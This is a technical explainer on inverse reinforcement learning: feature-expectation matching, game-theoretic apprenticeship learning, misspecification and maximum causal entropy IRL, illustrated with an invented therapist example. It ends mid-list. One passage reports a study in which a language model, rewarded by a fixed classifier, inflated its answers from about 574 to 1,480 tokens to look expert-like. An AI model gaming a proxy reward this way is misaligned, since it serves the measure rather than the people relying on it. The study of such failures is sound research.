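# Matching feature expectations or recovering the true reward in inverse reinforcement learning

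## What is observed, what is inferred, and a worked example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would explain a record of what someone did. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named two uses for it. An inferred reward might help a machine learn a skill from examples, or help a scientist understand what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

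The idea of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predates the name. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, credit it to Kalman's 1964 work on what engineers call inverse optimal control. Economists independently developed very similar mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, to estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures. The largest published application of IRL they know of is a route-choice model built from Google Maps data. It used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

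### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone who makes one choice after another while the world responds, partly at random. An MDP has five main parts:

- states, each a description of the situation at one moment, written s;
- actions, written a;
- dynamics, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
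- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later;
- a reward function R, which scores each state, or each action in each state.

A full specification also includes the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any part of the past that still matters. For example, if last week's session left a patient sore, the state should include soreness.

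A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) writes the probability of a history as the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability for the action taken and the dynamics' probability for the state that followed. A recorded history therefore depends on both the person's choices and how the world responded, but only the choices carry information about the reward.

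The return of a history is its total discounted reward, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a policy is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

### Features and feature expectations

Writing down R by hand is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to state the exact weights, so showing a machine how to drive is easier than writing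 down its reward. They report, from their own work and from talking to engineers in industry, that people commonly adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves acceptably.

Their simplification is to suppose that the relevant considerations are already on a list and only the weights are missing. Each item on the list is a feature, a measured quantity such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". The features of state s form a vector φ(s), and the reward is their weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is the vector of weights. The value of a policy then takes three lines to rewrite:

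V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ]

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) | π ]

V(π) = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w · μ(π)

The top line defines value, with E denoting the average over the histories that π produces. The middle line replaces R with the weighted sum. In the last line, w moves outside the average because the weights are the same at every step of every history. The average that remains is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which give the expected discounted total of each feature when someone follows π.

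Most of the argument over IRL goes back to that last line, which splits value into the feature expectations, which an observer can measure, and the weights, which an observer cannot. The feature expectations depend on the policy and the dynamics, not on anyone's preferences. To estimate them, Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features in each recorded history and average the totals. The records are finite and the sum is infinite, but discounting makes the missing tail small. If γ = 0.9 and a feature never exceeds 1, everything after the first fifty steps contributes at most about 0.05 to a total that could reach 10.

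The weighted-sum assumption allows a feature to be any function of the state, such as speed or speed squared. Features can also depend on the action without changing the derivation. But a consideration missing from the feature list cannot get its own weight, however much it matters to the driver.

### The problem with its reward missing

An IRL problem consists of an MDP without its reward function R, written MDP\R, and recorded behaviour from a person or system called the demonstrator, or expert. The task is to infer R. The analyst usually must also know or estimate the dynamics, and Rawat and Rust note that researchers often simply assume a value for the discount factor.

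An analyst can infer reward from behaviour only by assuming how the two are connected, and this assumption is called the behavioural model. If a demonstrator acts at random, the record reveals no preference, and if a demonstrator reliably chooses the worst option, an analyst who assumes competence will infer every preference backwards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common behavioural models. In the simplest, the demonstrator's policy is optimal. In the other two, the demonstrator can err or vary but chooses better actions more often than worse ones. These two differ in how they compute the long-run value of an action. Even with a behavioural model, more than one reward usually fits the same record, as Ng and Russell found in early work on the problem.

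The true reward is the reward that the demonstrator is assumed to be pursuing. Abbeel and Ng put "true" in quotation marks and remark that, for a driver, it is perhaps "personal happiness". Their practical problem is that nobody knows how to write happiness as a function of lane position and speed. In the technical sense, the true reward is the function that generated the choices, given the behavioural model. This function may or may not be what the person values.

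### A therapist and three exercises

In this invented example, a therapist chooses one of three exercises for a patient each session. Each exercise has two features, the function the patient gains and the discomfort the patient feels. The reward is function gained minus c times discomfort, so the weight vector is (1, −c).

| Exercise | Function gained | Discomfort | Reward per session |
|---|---|---|---|
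| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1 | 3 − c |
| Intense | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3c |

The number c is the amount of function the therapist would give up to spare the patient one unit of discomfort. The observer does not know c and has only the record, in which the therapist always picks Moderate.

This MDP has a single state. The same menu is available every session, and today's exercise has no effect on tomorrow's. A realistic model would need more states, because patients tire, improve and skip appointments. The record directly gives the therapist's feature expectations, which are 3 units of function and 1 of discomfort per session, or 30 and 10 as discounted totals when γ = 0.9. The value of the therapist's policy is therefore 30 − 10c, and the observer needs c to calculate it.

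### Four things one might want from the record

Suppose the clinic gives these records to a programmer. How the programmer should use them depends on the clinic's goal, and there are at least four possible goals.

If the clinic only wants to copy the therapist's actions, a program that always outputs Moderate does this perfectly. Learning to copy actions through a direct mapping from states to actions is called behavioural cloning, and it uses no reward. Osa and colleagues describe an early success, Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN project of the late 1980s, in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to turn input images into driving actions.

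Or the clinic may want a program that performs as well as the therapist, which is the goal of apprenticeship learning. Performance is measured by the therapist's own reward, although nobody has written it down. The program need not copy the therapist's actions. In motorway driving, for example, traffic differs on every trip, so replaying an old sequence of steering movements would fail. The program can match the therapist's performance without knowing the reward because, as derived above, two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng base their performance guarantee on this fact.

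Suppose a third clinic is about to sell the machine that Moderate requires, or to adopt a new painkiller that will halve the discomfort of Intense. The manager wants to know what the therapist would choose after the change. A program that has learned to output Moderate can't predict that choice if Moderate is no longer available. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this kind of transfer, where the dynamics change or new constraints apply. Its standard example is a robot that must work in the physical world after learning from demonstrations in a simulator, where reusing the observed policy can fail. Economists have long had the same need. Rawat and Rust describe the Danish tax on new cars, which has been among the highest in the world for so long that past data contain little variation from which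 to forecast the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates.

Finally, the clinic may want to know c for its own sake, with no plan to automate anything. A manager might ask whether the therapists weigh discomfort as heavily as their patients do. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) have this kind of question in mind in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They complain that most existing methods infer a reward less for insight than as "a mathematical intermediary for mimicking the demonstrator's exhibited behavior".

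Researchers classify these aims somewhat differently. Skalse and Abate count two motivations, imitation and understanding. Jarrett and colleagues separate replicating actions, matching returns and understanding behaviour. Prediction in changed conditions should be listed separately from understanding, because a manager can want a good forecast without caring about the therapist's motives, and a researcher may study those motives when there is no change to forecast. Researchers also use terms differently. Rawat and Rust treat "apprenticeship learning" as another name for imitation learning, whereas Jarrett and colleagues use it to mean matching the demonstrator's returns. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the scope of "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning", and adopts the convention that IRL learns the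 reward and imitation learning learns the policy.

### Where the two schools part

Researchers disagree about which of these aims require the true reward. One school holds that neither copying the therapist nor performing as well as the therapist requires it. On this view, an inferred reward may help find a good policy, but it can be wrong without harm as long as the resulting behaviour is right. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

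The other school is concerned with the remaining aims. If the clinic wants to forecast the therapist's choices from a new menu, a wrong value of c may produce wrong forecasts even though it fits the existing record. If the clinic wants to know how the therapist weighs discomfort, it needs the correct value of c. Skalse (2025) makes the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is not fundamentally important for imitation that the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's true intentions, but it is crucial for understanding an agent's preferences and motives.

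Stated this generally, the two positions are compatible, and a single paper can contain elements of both. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not depend on recovering the true reward, yet they justify learning a reward by citing reinforcement learning's founding premise that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is a reason to want the right reward, but their guarantee covers only the MDP in which the demonstrator was observed.

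## The case for matching feature expectations

Equal feature expectations guarantee equal value, but an apprentice (the program that learns from a record of demonstrations) cannot match the demonstrator exactly from a finite record. Abbeel and Ng therefore work out how much value the apprentice can lose when its feature expectations are only close to the demonstrator's.

### How much an imperfect match can cost

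They assume k features, each between 0 and 1, and a true reward R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s) in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Without some limit of this kind, a huge weight could turn a tiny mismatch into a huge loss. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and π̃ for the apprentice's policy, and suppose that μ(π̃) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. Then for any allowed weights w:

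|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E|

|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂

‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The top line holds because value equals weights times feature expectations. The middle line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths (‖·‖₂ denotes length). The last line holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of its absolute entries, which is at most 1 for the weight vector. With γ = 0.9, a policy's value can reach 10, so a mismatch of ε = 0.1 lowers the value by at most 0.1, a hundredth of that maximum.

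The bound holds for every allowed w at once, so the apprentice does not need to know which one is true. Abbeel and Ng find it helpful to picture the demonstrator as optimal, but their guarantee, unlike an inference about the reward, requires no assumption about the demonstrator's competence. This is a considerable advantage in a clinic where nobody knows how closely a therapist's choices follow the therapist's aims.

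### Two ways to find a match

The bound does not tell anyone how to find a matching policy, and trying them all is hopeless. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 4 to the power 16,384 deterministic policies. But reinforcement learning can find the best policy for a given reward without listing the rest. Abbeel and Ng therefore turn the search into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with a different provisional reward. Their max-margin method goes as follows:

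1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no greater than ε, stop.
4. Compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 finds the w that maximises the smallest difference w · (μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾) over all policies j on the list. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does the same computation when it separates two groups of points.

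Once the method stops, for any allowed reward, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the demonstrator. Which one may depend on the reward, which is unknown. The designer can inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one, and Abbeel and Ng show how to cut the list to at most k + 1 candidates. Alternatively, the program can compute the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations lie closest to μ_E. It follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start and keeping to it.

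The projection method is simpler. It keeps one running point μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy, and uses the gap w = μ_E − μ̄ as the provisional weights. After computing the best policy for those weights, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when the gap is no longer than ε.

Abbeel and Ng prove that either method stops within

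O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. As long as the remaining distance exceeds ε, each iteration multiplies it by a factor of at most √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)), which is slightly below 1. The distance is at most √k / (1 − γ) to begin with, so repeated shrinking brings it down to ε in the stated number of steps.

A second theorem covers the demonstrations. To reach the demonstrator's value to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

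m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

recorded histories. The number grows with the number of features, while the number of states does not enter at all. Even so, it can be large. With 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 histories. That is a worst-case figure, and Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer.

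*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) later made the search faster. It shows that the projection method is a version of the 1956 Frank-Wolfe algorithm for convex optimisation, and adds steps that take weight away from policies from earlier rounds that no longer help. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy takes about as many rounds as the one before.

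None of these procedures uses the true weights w\*. Abbeel and Ng write that their guarantees depend on approximate matching, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function". The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches the method in the same terms.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, go further and train no separate reward model. Their program estimates the discounted feature totals that will follow each action, and adjusts the policy directly to close the gap with the demonstrator. The gap serves as the weight vector, much as in the projection method. Because the features describe only states, the program can learn from video or motion capture without recorded actions. With one demonstration for each of ten simulated control tasks, it scored 16 per cent higher on average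 than competing methods. It also learns its own features, and Jain and colleagues can only conjecture that these are rich enough to express the demonstrator's reward.

### A match that never uses the therapist's exercise

Two policies with the same feature expectations can behave very differently. The therapist in the earlier example always picks Moderate, which gains 3 units of function and causes 1 of discomfort. Suppose the apprentice can also use a fourth exercise, Hard, which gains 5 units of function and causes 2 of discomfort.

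Start the projection method from Gentle, at (1, 0). The therapist is at (3, 1), so the first provisional weights are the gap between them, (2, 1). These weights reward discomfort, the opposite of what the example assumes about the therapist. Under them Gentle scores 2, Moderate 7, Intense 11 and Hard 12, so the reinforcement learning step returns Hard. The line from Gentle at (1, 0) to Hard at (5, 2) has its midpoint at (3, 1), which is exactly where the therapist is. The gap is now zero and the method stops after one round. (Dividing every number by 5, to bring the features between 0 and 1, would change nothing.)

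The resulting policy is a coin flip between Gentle and Hard. It averages 3 units of function and 1 of discomfort per session, so its reward is 3 − c on average, the same as Moderate's, whatever c is. It has the same value as the therapist's policy under every linear reward in these two features, and it never prescribes the therapist's exercise. The provisional reward that led to it had the wrong sign on discomfort, and this did no harm. For a clinic that wants only the therapist's level of performance, as a weighted sum measures it, this is a success. (Hard on its own would do at least as well for any c consistent with the therapist's choices, but an apprentice that aims only to match has no reason to prefer it.)

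If the program flips the coin once per patient, half the patients get Gentle for their whole course and the other half get Hard. A clinic might prefer to vary the exercise within each course. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows that any such mixture has an equivalent policy that randomises at each step instead. In each state, this policy chooses actions in proportion to the discounted number of times the mixture takes them there. Here, that means flipping the coin every session. Neither version resembles what the therapist does, but matching alone gives no basis for choosing between them and Moderate. Later methods break the tie by choosing the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one.

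The equality depends on the reward being linear in the listed features. Suppose the therapist's true reward is function gained minus c times discomfort squared, because one very painful session is worse than two mildly painful ones. Squared discomfort is 0 for Gentle, 1 for Moderate and 4 for Hard, so the apprentice's coin flip between Gentle and Hard averages 2. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the therapist's policy is worth 20 in total and the coin flip only 10, even though it matches both features exactly.

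Abbeel and Ng consider the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term. The apprentice's extra loss is then at most proportional to the largest magnitude of that term. This is reassuring when the term is small, but we can't tell how small it is from a list of features.

Adding squared discomfort to the list fixes the example, because only the therapist's own policy then matches. Let m, i and h be the probabilities of Moderate, Intense and Hard. Matching discomfort requires m + 3i + 2h = 1, and matching squared discomfort requires m + 9i + 4h = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 6i + 2h = 0, so i and h are both zero and m is 1.

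A longer list of features therefore protects against more possible rewards, but it leaves the apprentice less freedom and requires more data. In the extreme case, every state-action pair has its own feature. Any reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and Syed and colleagues' results imply that a matching apprentice must copy the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits.

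If the features are rich enough, matching their averages forces the whole distribution to match. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) deliberately rely on this in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. They fine-tune a language model so that, for each prompt, the average features of its answers match those of reference answers. The features are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, and Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that these are nearly rich enough. On coding and translation tasks, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

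### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithms on a 128 by 128 grid. The agent tried to move in one of four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a feature that indicated whether the agent was in it. About nine regions in ten carried no reward, and the rest had random positive weights. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for this hidden reward, so performance was easy to score.

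The max-margin and projection methods converged at similar speeds when the demonstrator's feature expectations were known exactly, with projection slightly ahead. Abbeel and Ng then estimated the feature expectations from samples and compared their approach with three simpler ones. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either the most common action there or the observed mix of actions. The apprentice came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. The first simpler method needed far more, and the regional rules never came as close because one rule per region is too crude for the task. The apprentice needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried reward.

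This is good evidence that matching can use data efficiently under favourable conditions. Here the features were exactly the right ones, and the apprentice had access to the dynamics and could solve each reinforcement learning problem exactly.

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. These included "nice", which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 iterations, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy for each style by inspection.

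They report that the apprentice reproduced every driving style qualitatively. The nice driver spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane, and the apprentice spent 60.4 per cent. The apprentice matched the nasty driver less closely, spending 32.0 per cent of the time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 46.7 per cent. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the drivers and apprentices could not be compared by score.

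Abbeel and Ng note that the weights behind the chosen policies generally make intuitive sense, with collisions negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, though their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other cars. The apprentice's weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, which looks like a strong preference for left over right. Nothing in the demonstration supports that preference, since the driver used neither lane. The weights produced the correct driving but would have misled anyone who read them as a description of the driver's tastes.

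### Can the apprentice do better than the demonstrator?

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with his own proposal. He prefers to call the provisional reward a classifier, because it distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the apprentice's. On this reading, the method is a form of imitation that uses reinforcement learning as a tool. Christiano writes that it will never outperform the demonstrator and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. If the features include the time of day at which the therapist schedules difficult exercises, a matching apprentice will reproduce that habit whether or not it helps. The designer can drop the feature, but then has no protection if the timing does matter.

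Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had made the first complaint in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). The bound has two sides, so the apprentice does almost as well as the demonstrator and "also almost as badly". Their remedy uses something the designer often knows, which is whether each feature is good or bad. Reverse the sign of the bad ones, so that discomfort becomes "freedom from discomfort", and every true weight is zero or positive. Scale the weights to add up to 1. The apprentice then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator:

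v\* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

This is a two-player game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the least favourable weights. The value v\* is never negative, because the apprentice can always match the demonstrator's feature expectations. It is positive when some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

For the therapist who uses Moderate, v\* is zero, since no mixture of the four exercises gives more function with less discomfort. A different therapist always uses Intense, which gives 4 units of function and 3 of discomfort. Hard gives one more unit of function and one less of discomfort, so it is better by exactly 1 per session under any weights that add up to 1. An apprentice that matches this therapist stays at 4 and 3, while Syed and Schapire's apprentice switches to Hard without needing to know how the therapist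 trades function against discomfort.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weights of features on which that policy does badly relative to the demonstrator and lowers the others. Finally, it returns an even mixture of all the policies it has found. The number of rounds grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k.

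Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
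| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both drivers closely, including crashes, and the game-theoretic method improved on both. But the apprentice drove the same way with the bad demonstrator as with no demonstrator (the last two rows are identical), so its improvement on the bad demonstrator came from the designer's knowledge that crashes are bad.

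The signs of the feature weights are part of the reward, so Syed and Schapire's method assumes some of what IRL sets out to learn. This is reasonable where the signs are obvious, but a designer who assumed that everyone dislikes collisions would have been wrong about Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, and would have had no guarantee about that driver's reward. If the sign for a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

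Christiano proposes raising the ceiling on performance by having the demonstrator use AI systems while demonstrating. An apprentice that matches the assisted demonstrator may perform far better than an unaided person. Christiano calls it an open question how far this can go.

### When the apprentice cannot reproduce the demonstration

Abbeel and Ng's convergence proof assumes that the apprentice has some policy that matches the demonstrator. Christiano describes a video game in which this assumption fails. The human player sometimes collects a star, and the learning program can't learn to do it. The feature "collects a star" therefore perfectly distinguishes the human from the program, and the provisional reward comes to favour stars. A program trained on that reward may try to collect stars and score very few points, although it could have matched the human's score.

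This does less harm if the program can never collect a star under any policy, because an exact solver then gains nothing by chasing one, and the projection method's final mixture can still match the score. The danger is greater when the program can get an occasional star by giving up many points, or when it learns by imperfect trial and error and spends its training on a goal it can't reach. A designer who keeps only the last policy instead of the mixture may also end up with one that aimed only at stars.

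Language models can go wrong in a related way. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a classifier to distinguish expert answers, written by a stronger model, from a smaller model's answers. It used eight features, including answer length and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then rewarded the smaller model for answers that the classifier attributed to the expert. When they kept the classifier fixed, the smaller model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the expert's answers averaged 532. The classifier ended up rating these overlong answers as more expert-like than the expert's. When they retrained the classifier against the model's latest answers, length stayed near 648 tokens. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's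 in 85.8 per cent of decided comparisons, against 58.1 per cent with the fixed classifier.

A provisional reward shows only how the current policy differs from the demonstrator's. It stops being useful once that policy changes, so Abbeel and Ng's method recomputes it every round. This corrects a policy that overshoots on a feature such as length, but it can't give a program an ability it lacks.

Christiano's remedy for the missing ability is to change the demonstration. The human inspects the provisional reward, sees that collecting stars distinguishes the human from the program, and keeps playing for points while avoiding stars. The designer then retrains the classifier and repeats the process until the classifier no longer uses anything the program can't do to distinguish the two. In a companion post, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes this as teaching the program whatever lies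 in the "intersection" of the two parties' abilities. The intersection can be small. If a human can move only by walking and a robot only by crawling, they share no way of moving, and the robot learns nothing about getting across a room. The remedy also requires a demonstrator who understands what the classifier is responding to and is willing to start again, so it can't be used with records that a clinic collected years ago.

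Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, keep the demonstration as it is and ask how well a limited learner can do. They use "misspecification" to mean that no policy available to the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour everywhere, which is narrower than the usual sense of a mismatch between model and reality. For example, a self-driving car may fail to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a humanoid robot's joints differ from a person's. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the learner has to practise in the environment to find out which ones hurt its performance most. Like Syed and Schapire, they aim for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward in a given class.

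They first show that a modest number of demonstrations can be enough in principle, but the procedure that achieves this compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks. They then use an earlier result to show that no efficient method works in every case. In the worst problems, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidate policies, which can double with each extra step of the task.

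Efficient learning therefore needs a further condition, which they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take the states that the demonstrator visits, and compare the best improvement that any action could bring with the best improvement that the learner's own policies could bring. The completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest shortfall over all the learner's policies and all the rewards in the class. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's loss over a task of H steps is at most

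Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|𝓡| / n)

where ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |𝓡| the number of rewards in the class and n the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the second and third terms. The first term stays, because it reflects what the learner is unable to do, but it grows only in proportion to H. In behavioural cloning, by contrast, an early mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar states where it makes further mistakes, and the loss can grow with the square of H.

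Earlier efficient methods started practice runs from states in the demonstrations, on the theory that those are the states worth knowing. But a limited learner may be unable to reach them. A robot that can't get off the ground, for example, gains little from practising the second half of a backflip. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding states that the learner can reach, such as those in recordings of less skilled robots with the same body.

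In one simulation, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze with a barrier across the demonstrator's route. Among the methods that practised in the environment, only the one that started from reachable states solved it. In other tests, the learner's limbs and joints differed from the demonstrator's. Starting from reachable states again sped up learning, while behavioural cloning did consistently badly. These experiments probably overstate the gains, because the extra states came from the best policy open to the learner, which a real project would not yet have. The theory also doesn't account for whether a learner can recover from a mistake, and beside a cliff it may be unable to.

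Another option is to let the learner stop when the dynamics differ from those in the demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies such learners and extends the analysis to demonstrators they cannot fully copy. Allowing the learner to stop causes a few unnecessary stops under the original dynamics but makes it much less likely to carry on too long under the new ones.

All these methods protect the learner against a whole class of rewards because the true reward is unknown. Not knowing it does no harm when the learner can match the feature expectations exactly. Otherwise, the learner has to choose which features to get wrong, and the right choice depends on the true reward's weights. Someone who knew that the video game player cared about points and was indifferent to stars could tell the program to ignore the stars.

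## Turning matched averages into predicted actions

Suppose the clinic has to book equipment and wants to know which exercise the therapist will use tomorrow. Matching feature expectations is not enough to predict this. When Hard is available, always picking Moderate gives the same averages as flipping a coin between Gentle and Hard, but the first policy uses the equipment for Moderate every session and the second never uses it. A forecast needs a probability for each action, and many sets of probabilities usually fit the same averages.

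Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that many policies produce the same feature totals, and that Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, called feature matching "fundamentally ill-posed" because usually no optimal policy matches the demonstrator's feature averages, while many randomised policies do.

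### The least committed forecast

Both papers rely on a principle, proposed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, of choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. The entropy of a choice is −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the options. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely.

The therapist who always picks Moderate averages 3 units of function and 1 of discomfort. With four exercises available, a policy has the same averages if it chooses Gentle and Hard with equal probability p, chooses Moderate the rest of the time and never chooses Intense. The entropy is 0 at p = 0 (always Moderate) and 0.69 at p = ½ (the coin flip between Gentle and Hard). It peaks at 1.10 when p = ⅓, so the principle predicts Gentle, Moderate and Hard with equal probability.

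The even split is an odd forecast for a therapist who has only ever used Moderate, and it results from using the averages while ignoring the individual choices behind them. Given only the averages, though, it is the cautious forecast. Suppose a forecaster incurs a penalty of −log p each session, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the exercise the therapist actually used. The even split has a penalty of 1.10 per session under every policy with these averages. A forecaster who is certain of Moderate incurs no penalty if that is right, but an infinite penalty the first time the therapist uses Gentle. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that, in general, the maximum-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case penalty among all forecasts based on the same averages. An analyst with the full record can do better by adding features. For instance, adding squared discomfort rules out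 every matching policy except always using Moderate.

### Why the multipliers act as reward weights

For a sequence of decisions, the 2010 paper replaces the entropy of one choice with a sum over all the steps, called causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer discount the later steps, for consistency with discounted rewards:

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | π ]

This adds up how unpredictable each action is to an observer who knows the current state but not what will happen next. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy with the largest H(π) among those with μ(π) = μ_E. Gleave and Toyer derive the solution with a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. They attach a multiplier to each feature, which acts as a price on any mismatch in that feature's total. With the multipliers collected in a vector w, the quantity to maximise becomes the Lagrangian:

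Λ(π, w) = H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

When w is fixed, the term w · μ_E is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises H(π) + w · μ(π). The second term is the value of π when the reward is w · φ. The multipliers, introduced one per feature only to enforce matching, are therefore the reward weights. The entropy term H(π) adds a bonus for unpredictability.

For a single decision with rewards r(a), the problem is to maximise Σ p(a) r(a) − Σ p(a) log p(a) while the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, r(a) − log p(a) − 1 has the same value for every option, so p(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)). With many steps, the same reasoning gives three linked equations:

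Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q is the long-run value of an action, and V is the value of a state. This policy is soft-optimal, meaning that an action's probability grows exponentially with its Q, but no action is certain. Replacing the formula for V with the largest Q in each state would give the usual equations for an optimal policy. In the soft version, having several good actions also raises a state's value, so a state with two actions of value 2 has a value of 2.69 instead of 2.

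The remaining task is to find multipliers that make the averages match:

1. Start with any weights w.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for w, working backwards from the last step.
3. Follow that policy forwards through the dynamics to get its feature expectations.
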